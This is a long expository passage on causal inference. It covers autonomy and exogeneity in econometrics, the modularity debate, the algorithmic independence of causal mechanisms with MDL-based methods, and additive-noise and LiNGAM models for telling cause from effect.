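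Schölkopf uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland as an example. Altitude affects average temperature. The stations' altitudes may be distributed differently in the two countries, but the way temperature falls with altitude should be similar, since the physics is the same. P(temperature | altitude) learned in one country should therefore be useful in the other. P(altitude | temperature) has no such advantage, because it depends on how many stations each country has at each altitude.

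For the information sense, suppose many hospitals use the same test but serve populations with different prevalences. Their reverse factors all lie on the curve above, so after visiting a few hospitals, an inspector could learn to predict the rate of positive results from the share of positive patients who are ill. The inspector could not similarly predict a hospital's prevalence from the quality of its test, unless hospitals with more cases tended to buy better tests.

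Mechanisms can be independent in one sense but not the other. When an engineer sets a thermostat so that the heating exactly offsets an open window, the strength of one path can be inferred from the strength of the other, so information independence fails. But a technician can disconnect the heating without changing how cold air comes through the window, so the mechanisms don't influence each other. With adaptive mechanisms the opposite happens, and one mechanism does influence another, as when a laboratory tightens its criteria because the disease has become common.

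### Autonomy

Economists had a version of the influence sense about half a century before Pearl developed the modern framework of causal graphs. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch introduced the concept of autonomy around 1930, according to Qin's *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics* (2014). A discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* describes Frisch's original concept as a feature of the economy, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. It contrasts this with Tjalling Koopmans's related sense, in which a relation is autonomous if an economist can take it out of one model and insert it in another.

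Frisch's compatriot Trygve Haavelmo used the idea to say what an equation in an economic model means. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, reconstructs the argument from a paper of 1943, which starts from two simultaneous equations:

$$y = ax + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x = by + \varepsilon_2.$$

The two equations form a loop, so they can't be represented by a DAG, but the same point applies. The coefficient a generally differs from the slope an economist would get by regressing y on x, although it looks like one. If a = 0.5, b = −1 and the noise terms are independent with equal variances, the regression slope is −0.25, which has the opposite sign to a. The coefficient a describes the result of an experiment. If a government set x from outside, the second equation would no longer apply, the first would still hold, and y would rise by 0.5 for each unit increase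 in x.

Haavelmo's example was a government that adjusts its spending to keep national income at a chosen level. The equations for consumption and private investment stay the same, and only the equation that determines income changes. In Pearl's view, modifying one equation and keeping the rest is the basis of every formalism for causal inference now in use. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified the procedure by removing the equation for the controlled variable, and in 1993 Pearl and others expressed this as deleting the arrows that point to the variable. In a factorisation, deleting those arrows means replacing one factor.

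According to Schölkopf, who cites the economist Kevin Hoover, Herbert Simon used invariance to define the correct order of causes as the one that suitable interventions leave unchanged. For the disease and the test, epidemics and new test kits both favour the order in which the disease comes first. The result depends on which interventions count as suitable, since sampling people by test result would favour the opposite order.

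### Weak and super exogeneity

Qin finds that autonomy has since disappeared from econometrics textbooks. The textbooks still cover exogeneity, which partly overlaps with it. An exogenous variable is, roughly, one that comes from outside the system under study. Pollock points out in *Weak Exogeneity* that by choosing a factorisation, an analyst decides which of two variables is dependent.

The most influential attempt at a precise definition is by Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, which became a journal article in 1983. They define the concept through the distributions of observable variables. A variable is exogenous for a given purpose if an analyst can condition on it without losing relevant information from the sample. To see what this requires, write

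$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x;\ \lambda_1)\,P(x;\ \lambda_2),$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the parameters of the two factors. X is weakly exogenous for some quantity of interest if that quantity depends on λ₁ alone and the two sets of parameters are free to vary separately, so that any possible value of one can occur with any possible value of the other. An analyst who wants to estimate λ₁ may then ignore how X came about.

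Pollock shows how this can fail with a market for a crop. Let p and q be the logarithms of price and quantity, measured from their averages. This year's quantity depends on last year's price, and this year's price depends on this year's quantity:

$$q_t = \pi p_{t-1} + \nu_t, \qquad p_t = \beta q_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second makes each year's price βπ times the previous one, plus noise. If we know that the market settles down after a shock, then βπ must lie between −1 and 1. Learning that π = 2 would tell us that β is between −0.5 and 0.5. The parameters are no longer free to vary separately, so quantity is not weakly exogenous for β.

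In the medical example, any prevalence can go with any pair of error rates, so the disease is weakly exogenous for the accuracy of the test. But the test is also weakly exogenous for P(D | T), since 0.333 and 0.014 could go with any rate of positive results. Weak exogeneity resembles the information sense of independence but is weaker, because it requires only that one factor not rule out any values of the other. In an unrestricted table, both factorisations meet this condition.

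X is super exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and λ₁ stays the same under a specified class of interventions on λ₂. The second condition is needed because, as Hendry and Santos (2010) point out in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, λ₁ may change when λ₂ does even if the parameters are free to vary separately. They add that the class must be specified because no process is invariant to every possible change. If the interventions are epidemics, the disease is super exogenous for the test's error rates, because 0.9 and 0.2 stay the same when prevalence rises. The test is not super exogenous for P(D | T) when someone forges the reports, because 0.333 falls to 0.1.

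Unlike failures of weak exogeneity, failures of this condition can be seen in data. Hendry and Santos look for sudden shifts in the explanatory variable on its own, then check whether the same shifts disturb the equation for the outcome. If they do, super exogeneity fails. The method needs shifts that are easy to detect. In their simulations, a standard test for parameter changes detected a drastic change to every coefficient less than 15% of the time when the long-run averages stayed the same. It nearly always detected a far smaller change that moved the averages, even one that lasted a single period.

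Pearl has two complaints about this tradition. The first (Pearl 2010, *Exogeneity Revisited*) is that it tries to extract a causal notion from joint distributions, which contain no causal information, so its answer depends on notation. If we describe the medical table by its four cells, 0.09, 0.01, 0.18 and 0.72, then P(D+) is 0.09 + 0.01 and P(T+ | D+) is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01). The two factors share parameters, so neither D nor T looks exogenous. If we describe the same table by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the factors share no parameters and D looks exogenous. The reverse factors, described by 0.27, 0.333 and 0.014, share none either, so T looks exogenous too.

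The first half of this complaint is a fair criticism of William Greene's popular textbook, where the test is whether the parameters of one factor appear in the other. It is a less fair criticism of the definition of weak exogeneity, which requires that the factors' own parameters can vary separately, however one writes the joint distribution. The second half is harder to answer, because the factors have parameters that can vary separately in both directions of factorisation.

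The other complaint is that nobody had said which changes should count when testing for invariance. Pearl proposes replacing super exogeneity with a single equation, P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). By this standard, the disease is exogenous with respect to the test, because both sides equal 0.9, but the test is not exogenous with respect to the disease, because the two sides are 0.1 and 0.333. In the version with age, the disease is not exogenous either, because the two sides are 0.825 and 0.9. The equation is much clearer than the definition it would replace, but it covers only one kind of intervention. An economist studying whether a relation will survive a change of monetary regime may reasonably want to name the class of changes, as Hendry and Santos do.

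### Where the causal content lies

There are two ways to understand what makes P(D) P(T | D) causal. On the first, calling the factorisation causal is a claim about interventions: forging reports would not change who has the disease, but infecting people would change the reports. Dawid's proposal to define causes by interventions is a version of this view, as is the argument of Bareinboim and colleagues that the empirical content of a causal graph lies in assumptions that controlled experiments could test. On this view, independence of mechanisms is evidence for claims about interventions. If prevalence and accuracy vary separately from place to place, there is reason to expect that changing one would not change the other.

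On the other view, the independence of the factors is itself the causal content. The world consists of separate mechanisms, each factor in the causal factorisation describes one of them, and predictions about interventions follow from that. This view is attractive partly because it doesn't seem to need anyone to intervene. Independence in the information sense can be defined by description length alone, and it applies to things we can't manipulate, such as stars, as well as to things we can, such as sprinklers.

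If independence means only the absence of influence, the views hardly differ, because modularity together with the Markov condition is equivalent to the truncated factorisation. They differ over whether the causal content also requires that the mechanisms carry no information about each other. Such information independence looks more like evidence of causal structure than like what makes a structure causal. In the house with the thermostat, the mechanisms carry information about each other because an engineer matched them. If the causal content lay in information independence, "opening the window lets in cold air" would become less causal the better the engineer matched them. That seems wrong, because a technician who disconnects the heating will find out what the window does, whatever anyone intended when installing the thermostat. Schölkopf's principle includes both senses of independence,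 so using it doesn't require choosing between them.

The intervention view has its own difficulty, which is that some systems don't let anyone change one part at a time.

### Can every mechanism be changed alone?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend modularity as part of what causation is. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argue that the causal Markov condition is implicit in the view that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject the view. Modularity is the premise that connects the two. If we can use causes to manipulate their effects, it must be possible to change each cause without disturbing unrelated parts of the system.

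The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks most machines aren't like that. Her main example in *Modularity* (2001) is a toaster. When the toast is done, a heated sensor expands and completes a circuit, a catch releases a lever, and the lever pushes up the rack. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but the rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move it separately as long as the toaster works as designed. The form of modularity that Cartwright attacks requires each effect to have a cause of its own that can set it to any value in its range, whatever the other causes are doing, and the rack has no such cause.

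Hausman answers that a cause usually needs other conditions to produce its effects, and that different effects need different conditions. The rack moves only if the bolt holds, and the bolt has nothing to do with breaking the circuit, so perhaps the bolt is the rack's private cause. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of the design that makes the causal laws what they are, and isn't one of the causes operating under those laws. Even if we count it as a cause, a properly built toaster always has its bolt in place, so the bolt doesn't vary and can't be used to manipulate the rack separately. We could include badly built toasters from the factory, but then a missing bolt may not be independent of other faults.

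Cartwright also argues that universal modularity has the strange consequence that nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused. If someone sealed a chain of mechanisms so well that no one could change one step without affecting them all, defenders of modularity would have to say that the steps inside don't cause each other, even if they look like ordinary causes.

We can learn about a cause even if our intervention also affects the outcome in other ways. Giving patients a pill puts medicine in their bodies, but it also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Doctors account for this by giving other patients a dummy pill and subtracting its effect. If recovery rises by 30 percentage points with the real pill and by 10 with the dummy, and the two effects simply add, the medicine itself contributes 20. Cartwright points out that an experimenter has to learn the size of the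 additional effect by other means anyway, even if it turns out to be zero.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, concede that Cartwright exposed gaps in their argument, and they rebuild it. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations of the Markov condition would also contradict the common expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) concludes that their argument is invalid, partly because they state modularity for pairs of variables, and that its conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition. Considering only pairs can mislead, as it does for the lamp that usually comes on when two coins differ. The comment gives a reformulation of modularity that makes the argument valid, but expresses doubt that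 it offers much new insight.

The toaster example threatens the truncated factorisation less than it may seem to, because Cartwright deliberately sets aside the form of modularity that Pearl uses. That form requires only that an alternative system be possible in which one law is different and the rest are the same, not that every effect have a private cause inside the system. Someone with a spanner can unbolt the rack and lift it, and the lever will stay where it is, as lever → rack predicts for do(rack up). Cartwright would say that this is now a different machine, and sees no reason why a suitable alternative should always exist. Pearl once defended modularity by arguing that questions about what would have happened are ambiguous without it, but Cartwright notes that any rule that always returns a yes or a no would remove the ambiguity.

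Real policies raise a similar problem, because they often change several things at once. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models of the whole economy had failed because their equations changed with the policy regime. Pearl answers that if a policy that raises X also has side effects, we should ask about do(policy), with all the factors it changes, instead of do(X = x). That is right, but somebody still has to know what the side effects are. In the example of the disease and the test, it is easy to believe there are none, because an epidemic doesn't alter the chemistry of test kits and forging a result doesn't infect anyone. It is much harder to believe this of a central bank whose actions the public watches.

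## How can one distribution show that its factors were not set independently?

Epidemics and new test kits show which factors change together, but researchers often have data from a single population in which no mechanism changed. They then can't check whether the mechanisms influence each other. They may still be able to check whether the factors carry information about each other, because one joint distribution determines its factors in both directions. This check requires a definition of information that applies to a single table of probabilities rather than to a random variable.

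### Information in single objects

The Kolmogorov complexity K(s) of a binary string s is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints s and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record itself.

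The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together:

$$I(s : t) = K(s) + K(t) - K(s, t),$$

where K(s, t) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. If neither string helps to describe the other, this is close to zero.

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, use T-shirts to explain why shared information points to a causal link. If two companies sell shirts with the same elaborate pattern, nobody believes that the designers came up with it separately. This inference requires the pattern to be elaborate. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each have to write down a thousand binary digits and who produce the same string. If the digits are those of π, the match doesn't show that the two people conferred. A short program can print those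 digits, so the two strings share little information even though they agree in all thousand places.

### Separate descriptions for separate mechanisms

The same reasoning applies to the factors of a distribution. Picture a source that emits values of X according to P(X), and a machine that takes in each value and returns a value of Y according to P(Y | X). If nobody matched the machine to the source, a description of one shouldn't help to describe the other. For any number of variables, Janzing and Schölkopf postulate that the true causal graph satisfies

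$$K\big(P(X_1, \dots, X_n)\big) = \sum_{j} K\big(P(X_j \mid \text{parents of } X_j)\big)$$

up to a constant. The shortest description of the joint distribution then consists of the shortest descriptions of the causal factors, placed end to end. Janzing and Schölkopf credit the postulate to Lemeire and Dirkx, who formulated it first.

The asymmetry between cause and effect comes entirely from describing the two factors separately. If the description of P(X | Y) could refer back to P(Y), the reverse factorisation would take no more bits than the causal one, because both would add up to the complexity of the joint distribution. Marx and Vreeken (2021) make the same point about data in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*. Describing x first and then y with the help of x takes as many bits, up to a constant, as describing y first and then x with the help of y. This chain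 rule for descriptions, like the one for probabilities, holds in either order.

### Two bell curves

Janzing and Schölkopf's main example has a binary cause and a continuous effect. Suppose a transmitter sends a low signal (X = −1) or a high one (X = +1) with equal probability, and a receiver measures a voltage Y. The voltage is normally distributed with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. If μ = 10, λ = 2 and σ = 1, low signals give voltages around 8 and high signals around 12.

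In the reverse direction, P(Y) has two equal peaks, at 8 and 12, and describing it takes all three numbers. Bayes' rule gives the other factor:

$$P(X = +1 \mid y) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{\lambda (y - \mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The probability of a high signal is 0.5 at 10 volts, 0.88 at 10.5 and 0.98 at 11. The curve's midpoint is μ and its steepness depends on λ/σ², and anyone who has a description of P(Y) can work out both. If every number takes 20 bits and the three original numbers have no pattern in common, the descriptions compare as follows:

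| Factor | Numbers needed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | none | 0 |
| P(Y given X) | μ, λ, σ | 60 |
| P(Y) | μ, λ, σ | 60 |
| P(X given Y) | μ, λ/σ² | 40 |

The causal factors take 60 bits and the reverse factors take 100, of which 40 are redundant.

If Y → X were true, the voltages would come first, with their two-peaked distribution, and a device would then produce a signal for each voltage. The midpoint of the device's curve would happen to lie exactly halfway between the peaks, and its steepness would happen to fit their distance and width. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that this coincidence is enough to reject Y → X without considering X → Y.

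Now suppose that such a device exists and that its manufacturer set the midpoint of its curve at 9 without regard to the voltages. The voltages that go with X = +1 would have a main peak at 12 and a small bump near 9.3, which comes from the upper side of the lower peak in the overall voltage distribution. The voltages that go with X = −1 would look like a bell curve with its right side cut short. The joint distribution would no longer consist of two Gaussians. Janzing and Schölkopf count six numbers for a detuned distribution like this, three for each factor, though five are enough because the sigmoid depends on only two combinations of its three numbers. Y → X would now satisfy the postulate, and X → Y would need the coincidences.

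The binary variable can also be the effect. Lemeire (2016), in *Conditional Independencies under the Algorithmic Independence of Conditionals*, discusses a case from *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* (2009) in which a normal variable Y sets X to 1 when it exceeds a threshold and to 0 otherwise. Suppose Y has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1. In the factorisation P(X)P(Y | X), P(Y | X) consists of the two pieces of a bell curve cut at 1. For the pieces to join up, P(X = 0) has to be 0.841, the share of the curve below the cut. If it were 0.5, the density of Y would jump from 0.14 to 0.76 at the threshold. P(Y | X) therefore determines P(X), and the postulate excludes X → Y. With a threshold of 0, P(X = 0) would be exactly one half, a number so simple that its fit with P(Y | X) would be unsurprising, and the postulate would no longer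 exclude X → Y.

### How much longer the reverse description can be

Reverse factors tend to be complicated because each depends on both mechanisms. Suppose a hospital may have any of N prevalences of a disease and any of M test kits. There are N possibilities for P(D) and M for P(T | D), but up to N·M for each of P(T) and P(D | T). Picking out one of ten possibilities takes about 3.3 bits, and one of a hundred takes about 6.6. With ten prevalences and ten kits, the causal factors therefore take about 6.6 bits in total, and the reverse factors take up to about 13.3.

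Twice as long is also the worst case. The joint distribution determines both reverse factors, so neither of them takes more bits than it does. The causal factors determine the joint distribution, so it takes no more bits than they do together. Hence, up to a constant,

$$K(P(Y)) + K(P(X \mid Y)) \leq 2\,\big[K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X))\big].$$

Janzing and Schölkopf construct distributions that reach this bound. In a version with hospitals, X lists whether one patient from each of a thousand hospitals is ill, and Y lists the patients' test results. Two coin tosses were made for each hospital. The first set the prevalence at 10% or 50%, and the second set the test kit's false positive rate at 20% or 5%. All the kits detect 90% of cases. Describing P(X) requires 1,000 bits, and describing P(Y | X) requires another 1,000, for a total of 2,000. But a hospital's rate of positive results is 27%, 55%,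 13.5% or 47.5%, depending on both tosses, so P(Y) requires 2,000 bits. P(X | Y) also depends on both tosses and requires another 2,000, for a total of 4,000. If all the hospitals used the same kit, the totals would be 1,000 bits for P(X) and P(Y | X) and 2,000 for P(Y) and P(X | Y).

A researcher could see this difference without enormous samples, because the number of repeated samples needed to identify every hospital's prevalence and kit grows only logarithmically with the number of hospitals.

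Blurring is another process that is simple to describe in only one direction. In an example by Janzing and Schölkopf, P(X) has four sharp peaks among 120 positions, and P(Y) has the same peaks smeared out by a random walk. "Take a certain number of random steps" is a short rule that turns P(X) into P(Y). A process that turns P(Y) back into P(X) could ignore its input and draw a new position from the four peaks, but its description would have to include the peaks' positions, which takes about 23 bits. Other processes may have shorter descriptions, but averaged over all placements of the peaks, the description needs at least as many bits as the blurring adds to the distribution's entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to record a value drawn from it.

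### When both directions share information

Sometimes the factors share information whichever way the distribution is factorised. Let Z be a fixed pattern of 1,000 random binary digits, and let X and Y be noisy copies of it in which each digit has a 10% chance of being wrong. Z never varies and the errors are unrelated, so X and Y are statistically independent and P(Y | X) = P(Y). But P(X) and P(Y) both contain the pattern, so describing the factors takes 2,000 bits in either direction. A graph in which a hidden Z causes both X and Y takes only about 1,000 bits, which suggests that Z exists.

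When every graph on the observed variables violates the postulate, Janzing and Schölkopf reject them all. They name a hidden common cause, biased sample selection, and a causal loop as possible explanations. Shared information alone doesn't show which is right.

Finding a graph that satisfies the postulate does not rule out a confounder. *From Dependence to Causation* (Lopez-Paz, 2016) notes that hidden common causes can reproduce any pattern of dependence if the functions connecting them to their effects are rich enough. Some of the resulting distributions will have factors that look independent.

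### Faithfulness as a consequence

Lemeire and Dirkx originally used the postulate mainly to justify faithfulness, which rules out independences that the graph doesn't imply. When a direct and an indirect path from X to Y cancel, the coefficients along the indirect path determine the direct coefficient. If the indirect coefficients are long decimals without any pattern, a short formula can replace all the digits of the direct one. Separate descriptions of the mechanisms would include those digits unnecessarily, so the postulate fails and we reject the graph.

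With coefficients of 2, 3 and −6, as in the earlier example, the formula is no shorter than the number it replaces. Lemeire's general condition is that a relation between the parameters of different mechanisms violates the postulate only if it takes fewer bits to describe than the parameter it determines. The lamp that usually comes on when two fair coins differ therefore does not violate the postulate. It is independent of each coin only because the other coin is fair, but one half takes very few bits to describe. If the coins had a bias of many digits and the lamp's four probabilities compensated exactly for it, the postulate would fail.

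For discrete variables, Lemeire proves that the postulate implies faithfulness if all the parameters are complex enough and three other conditions hold:

- the graph is minimal, with no unnecessary arrows
- no variable is an exact function of the others
- no mechanism is "proportional"

In a proportional mechanism, one cause multiplies the probability of the effect by the same number, such as 1.5, whatever the value of the other cause. Two independent causes then remain independent among the cases where the effect occurs. A single mechanism with a special form is enough to break any of the three conditions, so no two mechanisms need to be matched to each other.

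Lemeire and Janzing (2013) conclude that algorithmic independence is the better principle, because assuming faithfulness can lead us to reject a true graph only because one of its mechanisms is simple. Their argument assumes that simple parameter values are more common than a smooth distribution over all values would allow. That seems right for exact copies and fair coins, which do exist. A drawback of algorithmic independence is that whether a cancellation is acceptable or suspicious can depend on how many digits the coefficients have.

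### What the definition leaves open

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) traces this to the halting problem, which is that no general method can decide whether a program will ever stop. The length of any program that outputs a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity, but it is usually impossible to prove that no shorter program exists.

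Complexity also depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other. That constant can easily be thousands of bits, far more than the 40 redundant bits in the voltage example. Strictly, the theory applies only in the limit of long descriptions, so it cannot settle one short example. Janzing and Schölkopf leave the threshold for "too much" shared information open and compare it to the choice of a significance level. The comparison is a little generous, because a 5% significance level means the same thing to everyone, whereas 40 bits in one language may be 400 in another.

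Background knowledge also affects what counts as surprising. Any two human genomes share a great deal of information because both are human, so Janzing and Schölkopf would look for a closer relationship only in the information the two genomes share beyond that. In the voltage example, they likewise treat the general form of the two curves as background and count only the bits for the parameters.

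Real-valued probabilities cause another problem, because a coin might land heads with a probability that no program can compute. The coin would then have infinite complexity, while one with a probability of 1/π would be simple. Janzing and Schölkopf call it artificial to classify coins this way. Janzing and Steudel instead define the complexity of a distribution as the length of the shortest program for any distribution within some chosen distance of it. This avoids infinities but makes the complexity depend on the chosen distance. *Distinguishing Cause and Effect via Second Order Exponential Models* states that the algorithmic information of probability densities lacks a precise meaning.

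At any reasonable accuracy, a single medical table provides almost no evidence that its factors were not set independently. The reverse factors 0.27, 0.333 and 0.014 are less round than 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 only because the example started from round numbers. Three arbitrary probabilities would give three equally arbitrary ones in the other direction, and neither pair of factors would share information. The voltage example is different because a two-peaked distribution combined with an arbitrary sigmoid would take five numbers to describe, while the actual joint distribution takes three. The argument works only when the joint distribution is simpler than two unrelated reverse factors would normally produce.

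Samples also create false dependence. If Y is continuous, each observed value usually occurs only once, and the observed conditional distribution of X given Y is defined only at those values. Janzing and Steudel point out that the values where it is defined therefore reveal the observed distribution of Y. The same would happen in the true causal direction. Janzing and Schölkopf propose estimating the mechanism from a subsample that the researcher selects by looking only at the supposed cause. For the medical test, that could mean estimating its accuracy from equal numbers of ill and healthy people. The subsample then contains little information about the prevalence, and selecting people by the cause doesn't change P(T | D). If the estimates of the prevalence and the accuracy still share more information than the subsample's list of ill and healthy people can account for, the researcher should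 reject D → T.

The postulate fails for a time series whose behaviour doesn't change over time. The same mechanism produces each value from the one before, so the factors are identical instead of independent. Comparing the total lengths of the forward and backward factorisations doesn't help either, because the forward mechanism determines the long-run distribution of the series, and the two together determine the backward mechanism. The backward mechanism can therefore be more complex than the forward one only by a constant.

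### Counting bits in practice

Practical methods use the minimum description length (MDL) principle instead of the shortest program. The researcher chooses a class of models and looks for the model M that minimises L(M) + L(data | M), the bits needed to describe the model plus those needed to describe the data given the model. A more complicated model makes the first term larger and the second smaller. To compare causal directions, the researcher adds up four lengths for X → Y: a model of X, the values of X under that model, a model of Y given X, and the values of Y given X under that model. The researcher then does the same for Y → X and infers that the direction with the smaller total is the causal one.

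Janzing and Schölkopf sketched a rule like this but doubted whether it followed from their theory. The postulate compares descriptions of distributions, whereas MDL also counts the data, and perfectly compressed data take the same number of bits in either order. Marx and Vreeken resolve much of this doubt. They consider a distribution with finitely many values and rational probabilities, and suppose that the models are its true factors. The expected total for X → Y is then

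$$K(P(X)) + K(P(Y \mid X)) + H(P(X, Y))$$

up to a constant, where H is the entropy. The entropy of the joint distribution is the same for Y → X, so it cancels, and what remains is the comparison in the postulate. They add a warning for anyone who designs a code. The description of the conditional model must not make use of the data. Otherwise, in the wrong direction, the values of Y would help to describe P(X | Y), and the difference that the method looks for could disappear.

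The proof starts from the true factors, but researchers have to estimate them. A common rule uses half of log₂ N bits to describe each parameter, where N is the number of observations. With a thousand observations that is about 5 bits, so in the voltage example the causal model's three parameters take about 15 bits and the reverse model's five take about 25. If the class of causal models didn't contain quite the right curve, and its best curve fitted worse by a hundredth of a bit per observation, that would add 10 bits and cancel the advantage. With ten thousand observations it would add 100. Unless the class contains the true curve or one very close to it, the comparison soon depends on which direction the chosen curves happen to fit better.

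Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, similarly argue that existing methods hardly measure the cause. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) assumes that the cause is uniform after rescaling, so its description length is the same in both directions and cancels out. *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017) treats the cause as uniform over a grid. *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression* (2025) encodes it as if it were normal, whatever its shape. These methods therefore choose a direction almost entirely by how well one variable predicts the other. When Brogueira and Figueiredo used only the cause's part of four earlier scores, accuracy on real pairs was close to chance.

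Their own method borrows from the theory of lossy compression, which asks how many bits it takes to record values when small errors are acceptable. They first set the acceptable error with a standard rule for the width of histogram bars. For a thousand values whose middle half spans one unit, the rule gives bars 0.2 wide, which corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033. They then estimate the variable's information dimension, which measures how quickly the entropy of the histogram grows as the bars get narrower. It is 1 for a variable with a smooth density and 0 for a discrete one. The length assigned to the cause is

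$$L(X) = N \cdot \frac{\text{dimension}}{2} \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{\text{error}},$$

which for the smooth variable is about 4.1 bits per value. For the effect given the cause, the method fits a few families of simple curves and encodes the remaining errors as normal.

This gives the cause a larger role than the earlier methods do, but it's not clear that it measures what the postulate is about. L(X) is the length of a description of the sampled values, whereas K(P(X)) is the length of a description of their distribution. A uniform distribution has an extremely short description, yet in theory its values need as long a description as those of any other smooth distribution with the same middle half. Brogueira and Figueiredo reason from the principle that when one part of the score points the wrong way, the other should point the right way more strongly. In their results each part was informative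 on its own, but they found no sign of this compensation.

All these methods compress one data set at a time. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) instead studies compressing data from several environments, such as populations with different joint distributions. It defines a notion of causality that emerges from the compression, for cases where the data can't identify a causal model in the ordinary sense.

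## Why can the shape of the noise or of the function reveal the direction?

Practical comparisons of description length mostly measure how well one variable predicts the other. Another family of methods uses the distribution of the prediction errors. If X causes Y and the noise in Y is independent of X, the errors in predicting Y from X should follow the same distribution at every value of X. If we instead predict X from Y, the distribution of the errors usually changes with Y.

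### Independent noise fits both directions

Janzing and Schölkopf supported the causal Markov condition with a functional causal model, which gives each variable a function and independent noise. For X → Y, the model is Y = f(X, N), with N independent of X. Requiring the noise to be independent does not by itself restrict the joint distribution.

The table for the disease and the test can be reproduced in either direction. To get the test result from the disease, we draw a number N uniformly between 0 and 1 for each person, independently of their health. The test is positive if N is below 0.9 for an ill person, or below 0.2 for a healthy one. To get the disease from the test result T, we draw M uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of T. The person is ill if M is below 0.333 after a positive test, or below 0.014 after a negative one.

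Every joint distribution of X and Y has a functional model in each direction, just as it has a factorisation in each direction. To build the model from X to Y, let F(y | x) be the probability that Y is at most y when X = x, and define f(x, n) as the smallest y for which F(y | x) is at least n. If N is uniform between 0 and 1, then f(x, N) has the distribution P(Y | X = x). Swapping X and Y gives the reverse model.

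Even when we know the direction, the function isn't unique. Suppose healthy people tested positive when N was above 0.8 instead of below 0.2. The error rates and the predicted effect of every intervention would stay the same. But a person with N = 0.95 would now test positive if healthy and negative if ill, which is impossible in the first version. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances, so no data could show which version is right.

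Evidence about direction has to come from a restriction on f. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen picture the noise as a switch that selects one function of X for each observation. If nearby noise values can select entirely different functions, a finite data set reveals little about any of them. A natural restriction is Y = f(X) + N, in which the noise only moves a single curve up or down. They argue that this is a reasonable approximation if f changes smoothly with the noise and the noise stays close to some typical value n₀, because then

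$$f(x, n) \approx f(x, n_0) + (n - n_0)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial n}(x, n_0).$$

This gives additive noise only if the derivative is about the same for every x. An instrument whose errors grow with the quantity it measures doesn't meet that condition, even if its errors are small.

### Straight lines

In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM. For two variables, the model is Y = bX + N, where N is independent of X and at most one of X and N has a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

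Suppose parcels arrive at a depot evenly over one day, and sorting a parcel takes anything from no time to half a day, with every duration equally likely. Let X be a parcel's arrival time in days, N its sorting time and Y = X + N its departure time. Whenever a parcel arrives, its departure falls in a window half a day wide. In the reverse direction, the width of the window depends on when the parcel left:

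| Departure (y) | Possible arrivals (x) | Width of window | Density of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A reverse additive-noise model would be X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y. The function g can shift the range of X at each value of Y but can't make the width of that range vary with Y, so no g works, whether linear or nonlinear.

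Ordinary regression wouldn't reveal this. The best straight line for predicting X from Y has a slope of 0.8, and its errors are 0.2X − 0.8N plus a constant. These errors are uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it. They hardly vary among the parcels that leave earliest, but they span half a day among those that leave at 0.75.

Now let X and N be normal with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25. The ratio of the variances is the same as before, so the slope is again 0.8 and the error is again 0.2X − 0.8N. But jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the error is independent of Y, and X = 0.8Y + M is a valid reverse model in which the noise M has variance 0.2.

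Among smooth, positive densities, only the normal distribution allows this. Let R = X − cY be the error in the reverse direction, and let a and e be the logarithms of the densities of X and N. The log density of Y and R together is

$$a(r + cy) + e\big((1 - bc)\,y - br\big).$$

If R and Y are independent, this must be a function of y plus a function of r, so differentiating once by each must give zero:

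$$c\,a''(x) = b(1 - bc)\,e''(n).$$

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on n. Since x and n can vary separately, both sides are constant. The two log densities are therefore quadratic. Neither can be a straight line, because no density on the whole number line has that form, so X and N are normal. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, from the 1950s, gives the same result without assuming smooth densities.

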